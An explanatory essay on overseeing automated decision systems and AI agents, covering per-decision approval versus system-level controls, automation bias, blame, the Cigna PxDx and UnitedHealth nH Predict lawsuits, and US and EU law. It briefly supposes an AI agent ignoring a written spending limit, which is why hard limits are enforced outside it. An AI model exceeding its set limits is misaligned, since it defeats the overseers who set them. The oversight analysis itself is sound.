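# Overseeing automated decision systems: approval of each decision or control of the system

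## Two ways to oversee automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes or proposes decisions about people, money or operations. Some of these systems apply fixed rules. Others are AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and act through tools such as files, accounts or payments. There are broadly two ways to oversee such a system. A person can accept or reject each decision before it takes effect. Or people can set the system's goals, limits and permissions, test it, watch its results, and change or stop it, while letting most of its decisions take effect without review.

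An imaginary online retailer uses software to handle refund requests. In the first year, the software reads the customer's complaint, the order history and the returns policy, then proposes an answer, such as paying £40 or refusing. A clerk opens the file and clicks accept or reject, and the retailer pays nothing until then. In the second year, the software pays or refuses refunds on its own. A manager has capped it at £200 per refund and barred it from paying any card except the one the customer used. Requests above the cap and complaints that mention an injury go to a clerk. Every day, two or three people re-examine a random batch of the previous day's decisions, and the manager can switch the software off.

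The retailer uses *decision-level approval* in its first year and *system-level control* in its second. The two are easy to combine. The second year still includes some approvals, because the software passes a decision to a person when a set condition is met, which is usually called *escalation*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a similar combination in hospitals, where a radiologist can override one wrong reading, a governance committee can restrict the same tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend its use. An organisation may also choose between the methods according to the risk of each kind of decision.

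### In, on and over the loop

Much of the writing on the subject sorts people by their position relative to a "loop". Someone *in the loop* approves each decision. Someone *on the loop* watches the system work and can intervene. A clerk would be on the loop if the retailer's software held every refund for ten minutes while the clerk watched the queue with a stop button at hand. Someone *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate, as the manager does in the second year.

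People use these terms more loosely than that. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" covers both a worker who labels training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the system still produces a decision and the person can only stop or alter it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. By this test, a clerk whose sign-off is compulsory is in the loop even if they click accept all day without opening a file. The log will show thousands of human approvals, but they are all *nominal*, meaning that the approver never examined the case.

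Baum and Laux also classify on-the-loop oversight by when it happens. A person may watch the system live, review its logs every day or week, or set its limits before it runs and revise them afterwards. Only live watching can change the current decision. "Over the loop" mostly refers to the other two, which affect later decisions.

These ideas go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, in which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer could share control of remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten "levels of automation" became the standard scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Baum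 and Laux put the break between gate and switch between levels 5 and 6, which are only one step apart on the scale. If no clerks work over a weekend, a level-5 refund system pays nobody, while a level-6 system carries out every proposal it makes.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the title of the original table limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one refund. The retailer's software in its second year is at level 7 or higher for every small claim, yet the manager may still firmly control the total, the error rate and the rules. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an order. A computer that only narrows down the options ranks low on the scale, but if the person cannot find out which options it dropped,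 it may have more power over the decision than one that openly picks. The same applies when a clerk sees only the file that the software assembled.

Sheridan and Verplank also described *supervisory control*, in which people assign tasks to machines and then monitor them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists the five jobs Sheridan gave such a supervisor: plan the task, teach it to the computer, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. As the machine does more, people can monitor less of its work without slowing it to human speed, so the supervisor's useful work shifts to planning and teaching before a run and learning after it.

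Business writers reached a similar place from the direction of volume. In 2021 Ross and Taylor, in *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, described "micro-decisions", the millions of small choices a day that a digital company makes about single customers, products or transactions. Staff with spreadsheets cannot make them. Managers therefore have to stop making decisions and start making "decisions about decisions", through rules, parameters and algorithms. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 3*, from Taylor's company, gives the case of an insurer whose software chose offers for customers in real time while the marketing team studied data on its choices, tried rival strategies against the current one, and changed the system accordingly. (The post calls this "on the loop"; under the definitions above it is over the loop. It is also a company's account of its own client.)

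Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a person in the loop is today's default, and many expected people to move to on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at the start, then gradually released as confidence grew. The law prevented this in a defence project, because it required humans to be responsible for lethal decisions whatever the technology could do. These expectations are little evidence of how well the move turns out.

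### What the manager controls

Under decision-level approval, the manager can mainly adjust the number of reviewers, their training, and the time they have for each case. System-level control gives the manager more options. The right-hand column shows what each option could mean at the retailer.

| Control | What the manager settles | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should achieve, and which aim wins in a conflict | Pay valid claims promptly; never count a refusal as a saving |
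| Permitted actions | Which tools, data and accounts the system may use | It may refund the original card; it may not close an account |
| Limits | How much, how often, how fast | £200 per refund and a ceiling on each day's total |
| Escalation thresholds | Which conditions send a decision to a person | Claims above £200, or any mention of injury |
| Testing before release | Which cases the system must get right before it meets customers | Past requests with answers that experienced clerks agreed on |
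| Sampling | How many finished decisions people re-examine, and how they pick them | 300 a day, at random |
| Monitoring | Which figures people watch, and which values raise an alarm | Refusals by product and region; complaints |
| Change control | Who may alter the model, rules or limits, and after what checks | A second person's consent, a fresh test, and a copy of the old version |
| Shutdown | Who may stop the system, and what happens to waiting cases | The duty manager; requests queue for clerks |
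| Redress | How a wronged person gets a decision reopened | A reply reaches a clerk who has the power to pay |

A limit can be a *soft block*, a warning that a user can override, or a *hard block*, which the user cannot override. With an AI agent, it matters a good deal where the limit is set. If the manager writes "never refund more than £200" into the agent's instructions, the agent will probably comply, but if the payment service itself rejects anything larger, the limit holds even when the agent doesn't comply. Baum and colleagues use the term "normative agenda" for the written purposes, boundaries, considerations and escalation triggers under which an agent works. They point out that the agenda is only a statement of intent unless a mechanism makes the agent respond to it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, place most such mechanisms in the "harness",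 the software around a model that holds its credentials, spending limits, approval gates, monitoring and recovery procedures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes permissions by what a system may read, what it may infer, which tools it may call and which actions it may take. The refund software needs to read the order history, but that doesn't mean it may use the history to infer which customers are too poor to dispute a decision.

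Zhu and Cai include redress among the controls because the people a system affects usually neither delegated anything to it nor operate it, and so need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. The retailer's customer, for example, never agreed to the £200 cap and cannot see the dashboard.

### How many decisions people can check

Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 requests a day, and reviewing each one properly takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, which would require about 71 reviewers working seven hours each without breaks. With only ten reviewers, each decision would get about 25 seconds, and the approvals would become a formality even though nobody had decided they should.

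Now suppose the software gets 1% of its decisions wrong, which makes 100 wronged customers a day. (Some wrong decisions favour the customer, but leave those aside.) A random sample of 300 decisions costs 15 hours of checking, or a little over two people. Each decision in it has a 0.99 chance of being right, so the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong decision is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

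So two or three people can learn within a working day, with about 95% confidence, whether the software is making mistakes at this rate. This assumes that they recognise every mistake they check. If they spot only half, their chance of finding any falls to about 78%. If only one decision in a thousand is wrong, a day's sample has a 26% chance of containing a mistake, and the retailer needs about ten days of sampling to reach 95%.

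Measuring the error rate also takes a larger sample than finding a mistake. Three wrong decisions in a sample of 300 give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A manager who wants to know whether last week's update increased the error rate needs a much larger sample, or several weeks of samples.

On average, the sample contains three of the 100 customers wronged that day. It can help the other 97 if the errors share a cause. For example, the software may read "arrived in pieces" as an admission that the customer broke the item. An engineer can then search the log for that phrase and reopen every matching case, correcting decisions for hundreds of people, including some from last month. If the three errors are unrelated, the other 97 customers keep their wrong answers unless they complain, and some won't.

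Approval of each decision has nearly the opposite strengths. A clerk with three minutes can see that a customer attached a photograph the software ignored, and can stop the refusal before it reaches her. But 71 clerks with 140 files each are unlikely to notice that the software refuses claims from one region twice as often as from another. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a professor's calendar. Each refusal is reasonable because the slot is full or the request came late, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whom the professor regards as a primary duty. She would not have noticed this by approving each refusal separately, though a weekly count would have shown it if someone had thought to count students.

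That proviso applies to system-level control as a whole. Limits and escalation thresholds can prevent only harms that somebody foresaw. Sampling and monitoring can detect unforeseen harms, but only after the money has gone out. When a decision is both irreversible and unusual, requiring a person to approve it has a real advantage, if that person is paying attention.

### What checking does to the checker

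There are reasons to doubt that the person is. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add two more in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with the machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests. They also review studies of experienced programmers who take shortcuts when supervising coding agents. These programmers treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence is early or self-reported. The approval rates that makers of coding agents can now measure are stronger evidence.

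At the retailer, these effects would show up in the *override rate*, the share of the software's proposals that reviewers reject or change. But a rate of 0.5% could mean either that the software is excellent or that the clerks have stopped reading. To find out which, the retailer would have to give some of the same files to people who cannot see the software's proposals, and compare the results.

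In *Ironies of Automation*, which covers chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that this problem gets worse as the machine gets better. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, typically monitoring and taking over when something fails. Skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may now be an inexperienced one, yet taking over when the process is already going wrong requires more skill than usual. The operator also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.

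Monitoring works no better in her account. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The refund reviewer has a milder version of the same problem. Even with full staffing and three minutes per file, she sees only one or two wrong proposals among the 140 she reviews in a shift. Her task is more active than watching a display, so the half-hour figure does not apply to it directly.

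Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, a person has no clear standard by which to judge its decisions. The monitor, she wrote, "has been given an impossible task". She thought that operators could at most judge at some higher level whether the results were acceptable. This partly supports system-level control, but controlling the system also requires knowledge of the work. Someone must still write the test cases, recognise a wrong refund in the sample and run the desk by hand after a shutdown, and those people learned the work by deciding refunds themselves. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

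She proposed remedies, including a period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and systems that fail obviously instead of compensating for a fault until it can no longer be controlled. Mitchell and colleagues now recommend similar measures, including deliberate friction in the interface and rotation of the people who oversee the system. These measures all take staff time, which the automation was meant to save. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

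### Who gets the blame

The same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who is held responsible after an accident. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

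Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. A clogged pipe had started the accident, and plant managers had known about trouble with that pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed operator error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage blamed only them. She sees the same risk in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the self-driving car and take over in an emergency, afterwards faced a possible manslaughter charge.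 These accidents show that people can blame whoever is at the controls before asking what that person could see, though a few famous cases cannot show how common this is.

The retailer could easily create a small crumple zone of its own, in which a clerk is blamed for the system's mistake. If ten clerks approve 10,000 proposals at 25 seconds each and a customer with a valid claim is refused, the log will show a clerk's name beside the refusal. Three separate questions are easily confused in that entry.

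In the first year, the clerk can change a refund's outcome with one click. In the second year, the manager can change the outcomes of future refunds, and whoever handles complaints can change those of past ones.

*Who knows enough to do so?* Possibly none of these people does. The engineer may know that the software misreads photographs but lack the authority to reopen a case, while the clerk who has that authority may not know about the fault. Baum and Laux argue that being in the right position in the process is of little use without information, capacity and authority, and Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove effective control.

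Baum and colleagues argue that the person or institution that set the terms on which the system runs should answer for its decisions, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral claim, and a court or an employer may judge differently. When the retailer moves to system-level control, it removes the clerk's name from the refusal, and the customer has nobody to ask unless the retailer adds the manager's name.

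## Health insurers whose doctors sign off denials proposed by software

American health insurers have long worked something like the refund desk in its first year. An insurer may refuse to pay for care it considers not "medically necessary", but in many states one of its own doctors, usually called a medical director, must review the claim first. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing such refusals in bulk. They based this on internal company documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

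### How PxDx produced a denial

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna had brought in to find savings, drew up a list of tests and procedures and of the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. As ProPublica describes it, a claim then went through these steps:

1. The patient has the test, and the bill reaches Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
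2. Software looks for that pair of codes on the list. If the pair is there, Cigna can pay automatically.
3. If the pair is missing, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sends it, with many others, to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs the whole batch electronically, without opening the patients' files.
5. Each patient gets a letter with the medical director's signature, and may appeal.

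One former Cigna doctor said of the fourth step, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." These doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's test because the denials needed their signature.

Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month. The total time is easy to work out:

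300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

300,000 × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours

A doctor on a 40-hour week works about 350 hours in two months. All 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's time, while reviews of five minutes each would have kept about 70 doctors fully occupied. Five minutes is only an illustrative figure, but even at 45 seconds a claim, the doctor with 60,000 denials would have had to work every hour of the month. Even if most claims were rushed so that others could be reviewed carefully, 100 hours is enough for only 1,200 five-minute reviews, or 0.4% of the total.

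One of that doctor's 60,000 denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician who had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled Cigna, and it paid. The case suggests that requiring doctors to open the file is not enough, since the second doctor's letter cited van Terheyden's records and the outside reviewer still found the decision wrong.

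### The decision that managers took

Before PxDx, denying a claim required a nurse to screen it and a medical director to review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. Paying a small claim was cheaper. The cost of a real review protected patients with small claims, whether or not anyone intended it to, until a doctor could sign 50 denials in ten seconds.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. In a company presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was roughly $135 per denied claim, less than the cost of reviewing one in the old way. The officials acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test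 to the list.

This was the decision that mattered to those 17,800 patients, and managers made it once for all of them. In the terms used here, PxDx was system-level control with nominal approval of each denial. Managers set the rule, estimated its savings and tracked how fast it ran, and each medical director received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica describes no comparable measure of how many denials were correct. The patient's letter named a doctor who may have had no part in writing the list, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

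Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so only the bill is in dispute. In court, the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to one of the lawsuits that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it both to pay for cheap, common tests and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

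Muney's defence is more interesting than Cigna's because he acknowledges that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. He told ProPublica that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors at everyone's expense. If the list is right, a doctor who looks up the same two codes adds nothing, which is a respectable argument for system-level control. But somebody then has to test the list, check a sample of denials against full patient records, and tell patients that their claims were refused under a rule. The argument also depends on two codes being enough to settle medical necessity. Two former Cigna doctors thought the system unfair, and said that the claims reached them without even the patient's race or gender. The public programmes Medicare and Medicaid also block some payments automatically, but for wrong coding,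 not on medical grounds.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

The dispute at UnitedHealth is over nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of *post-acute care* a patient will need. Patients leaving hospital after a fall or a stroke often need weeks of such care, for example in a nursing facility with daily therapy. Many of these patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

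A forecast of this kind can help a family plan, for example by showing roughly when to have a stairlift fitted. The problem is that managers reportedly held staff to it. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor had advised.

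Suppose that a care coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast stay of 20 days. If the target applies to each stay, she can depart from each forecast by less than five hours. If it applies to her whole caseload, she has ten days to spare across 1,000 forecast days. One patient with an infected wound who needs two more weeks would put her four days over, and she could then meet the target only by getting other patients discharged earlier than forecast. She can still recommend a longer stay for any patient, but hardly ever, and she bears the consequences when she does.

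A target like this one would leave approvers the time and information that PxDx's approvers lacked, but discourage them from using either. It would also make comparing forecasts with actual stays an unreliable check on the tool. Patients with the same diagnosis recover at different speeds, so lengths of stay should vary widely around the forecast if they depend on recovery. If staff end stays to fit the forecast, the records will show patients leaving close to the predicted day, and a manager who compares the two will conclude that nH Predict is highly accurate. The override rate will also be low, because the target limits how far staff can depart from the forecast.

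UnitedHealth disputes the account. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the division that contains naviHealth, said the tool is a guide for planning recovery that takes account of the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities. Qualified physicians decide medical necessity, the spokesperson said, "not AI". Even if that is true, the target could still have worked as described, because a physician may sign every denial while the coordinators who prepare the cases try to match the forecast. Records of how the company evaluated and paid both groups would help show whether this happened.

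### The two lawsuits in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether either insurer broke the law. Both cases are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in California in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, but that the PxDx software decided it instead. Cigna moved to dismiss the case, arguing that, since the plaintiffs themselves said doctors were using the software, a medical director had made each decision. A judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The main ruling is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025),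 issued that March. Judge Dale Drozd did not accept that a plan's requirement is met "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicts with the plan's plain language, and let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

In the same ruling, Drozd dismissed the claims against Cigna for the unpaid benefits themselves, because no plaintiff had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint and let some of them proceed under California's unfair-competition law.

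The judge did weigh evidence on one point, whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter setting out the codes and the policy applied, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on record. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled the claims of those three, who included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, lost two of his legal claims because they were filed too late, based on his own complaint's mention of a 2016 letter that referred to PxDx. Cigna later denied, in its answer to the complaint, that it had sent the letter. Even with lawyers, patients seem to find it hard to establish whether software denied their claims.

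The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed a third plaintiff, leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. By the end of that month, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

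*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* began in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used the nH Predict software to override doctors' judgements. Its claims are breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) reported on 13 February 2025 that a judge had allowed the contract claims to proceed. According to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, and later confirmed that the surviving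 claims concern breaches of the plan's own terms.

On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for evidence in six of seven categories. Becker's reports that UnitedHealth had to produce its documents analysing nH Predict, its policies on post-acute claims back to January 2017, papers on its internal AI review board, and the names of the medical directors and coordinators involved in denials for 300 patients. It also had to produce performance evaluations and pay records for both groups of staff, which are the documents most likely to show whether a target constrained them. The judge refused requests for the tool's source code, its underlying medical guidelines and all employee disciplinary records. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's note, suggests from the order that the inner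 workings of such tools may be open to court-ordered disclosure. That seems right about how managers used nH Predict, but not about its code, which the judge left undisclosed. The order establishes only that the documents may be relevant to the case.

By August 2026 the parties were arguing about damages, and the court had not yet certified a class. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for insurance because the price included a review process that nH Predict had replaced. UnitedHealth wanted to add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

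Both cases thus depend heavily on what the insurers had promised. Cigna's plans mentioned a medical director, and Drozd held Cigna to that wording. An insurer that promised only to apply a list of accepted procedures and have a doctor look at appeals would be much harder to sue on this basis, though its patients would be no better off unless the list was good.

### Why reversed appeals are not an error rate

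People often describe nH Predict as having a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the number to the Lokken complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800, so on these figures alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between about 0.2% and nearly 100%.

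The 0.2% is doubtful. It matches a general figure from federal data for 2021, when insurers issued more than 49 million denials and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, as Rogin reported on *PBS News Hour*. Members of Medicare Advantage plans appeal far more often. In 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, those plans made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for advance approval and denied 3.2 million. Members appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so about 10 of every 100 denials were reversed. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 88 unappealed denials in every 100 were right, to about 98%, if all 88 were wrong.

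Appealed cases are not a fair sample of all denials, so the reversal rate could be higher or lower than the error rate. People are more likely to appeal when their case is strong, the bill is large and their doctor will help with the forms, which would raise the reversal rate. But people who are very ill, or who don't know that they can appeal, also leave strong cases unappealed, which would lower it. An insurer may also reverse a denial that was reasonable on the original file because it has since received new records, or because paying costs less than arguing.

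The newsletter also reports findings by federal investigators on nursing-facility stays. About 95% of appealed denials ended in approval, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. These high rates suggest that insurers refuse many stays without being able to defend the decision, but a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence that naviHealth's decisions were worse than others'. A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, a finding the magistrate judge mentioned in her order on documents. This increase is more telling because it does not depend on who appeals, though it doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong, since some earlier approvals may have been too generous.

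Appeals also do little to restrain the insurer. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the nerve test would lead to about 890 appeals a year, and even if all of them succeeded, 95% of the denials would still stand.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a doctor or other qualified professional to make or review the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues. Arizona, Texas and Maryland passed laws with similar aims in 2025. Medicare's rules for private plans require a physician or another suitable professional to review a medical denial before the plan issues it.

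California already had a similar requirement. The Cigna plaintiffs accuse the company of breaching, well before SB 1120, an older provision of the state's Health and Safety Code under which a competent licensed physician must decide such denials. Cigna had been using PxDx for over a decade when ProPublica wrote about it, and regulators learned about the 1.2 seconds from journalists. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, and a former California insurance commissioner called for an investigation. So the main problem was probably not a lack of rules requiring a doctor.

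The newer laws are better judged by what they require of the doctor besides a signature. The table covers four of these laws and WISeR, a federal trial described below. It does not include requirements that other laws may add.

| Rule | Minimum time per case | Information the reviewer must use | Independence | Check on the quality of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | None | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Must be competent in the clinical issue; nothing on targets | None; the insurer must periodically review how the software performs |
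| Arizona HB 2175 | None | No detailed list, but each denial needs an individual review | Must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source | None |
| Texas SB 815 | None | None specified | Software may not make an adverse decision, even in part | None; the regulator may inspect how the insurer uses the software |
| Medicare Advantage rules | None | Medical history, physician's recommendations, clinical notes | Must have expertise in the relevant field | No measure of each reviewer's work |
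| WISeR | None | Medicare's existing coverage criteria | Must be a licensed clinician; the company shares in the savings | Quality scores for the company affect its pay |

These laws are strongest on the information a reviewer must consider. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot have considered 50 medical histories, so PxDx as the former employees describe it would fail California's test and probably Arizona's. nH Predict is a harder case. SB 1120 bars a tool from basing its determination *solely* on a group dataset, and nH Predict arguably complies because its forecast combines data on six million other patients with this patient's mobility and cognition. Medicare's guidance of February 2024 is more direct. It allows a plan to use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but not to end post-acute care based on the prediction alone. A coordinator under a 1% target could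 still comply on paper by noting some clinical reason on the day the predicted stay ends.

None of the rules sets a minimum review time, understandably, because some cases are obvious and keeping a file open longer doesn't ensure that a doctor reads it. Regulators could instead ask for evidence of how reviews are done: how long each reviewer had the file open, which records they viewed, how often they rejected the software's proposal, and how often a second doctor who had not seen the proposal agreed with them. Insurers already have most of this in their logs, as Cigna's scorecards suggest. But the newer laws mainly require checks on the software and do little to verify the doctor's review.

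Arizona comes closest to addressing independence, and European data-protection law has its own tests of whether a person's involvement is meaningful. But "independent judgement" describes the doctor's state of mind when deciding, and managers can influence that through a scorecard without giving any instruction about a patient. A rule against tying anyone's pay or evaluation to a forecast would be easier to enforce. States also generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, or coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken had he lived in California.

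Medicare's own experiment, WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model), began in six states in January 2026. It introduces advance approval for selected services in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. Technology companies use AI to help screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. Under the model's 2025 design, the companies that employ those clinicians earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their scores on quality measures.

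## European law on when a person must take part

European law began by giving people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone, whereas American laws on medical denials specify who must make the decision. The European right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the process, so courts have had to decide how much that human must do. Newer EU laws also regulate how companies design, staff and monitor the system.

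### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 covers any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that works without human intervention. The text describes a right, but it operates as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

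The ban has three exceptions. A company may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

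Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from the Irish regulator, treats processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". For example, a lender's software might decide 1,000 online applications a day. If the lender accepts that Article 22 applies, it must offer a human review to anyone it refuses. If 20 people a day ask for a review and each takes half an hour, the reviews take ten hours. The lender could instead pay a clerk to click "confirm" on all 1,000 decisions at ten seconds each, which takes less than three hours. If those clicks counted as human intervention, the lender would save about seven hours a day and no longer need an exception, but its customers would lose their right under Article 22 to contest a refusal.

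The Article 29 Working Party (2018), then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, warned in its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, and courts did not test the point in major rulings until five years later.

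### When the score is the decision

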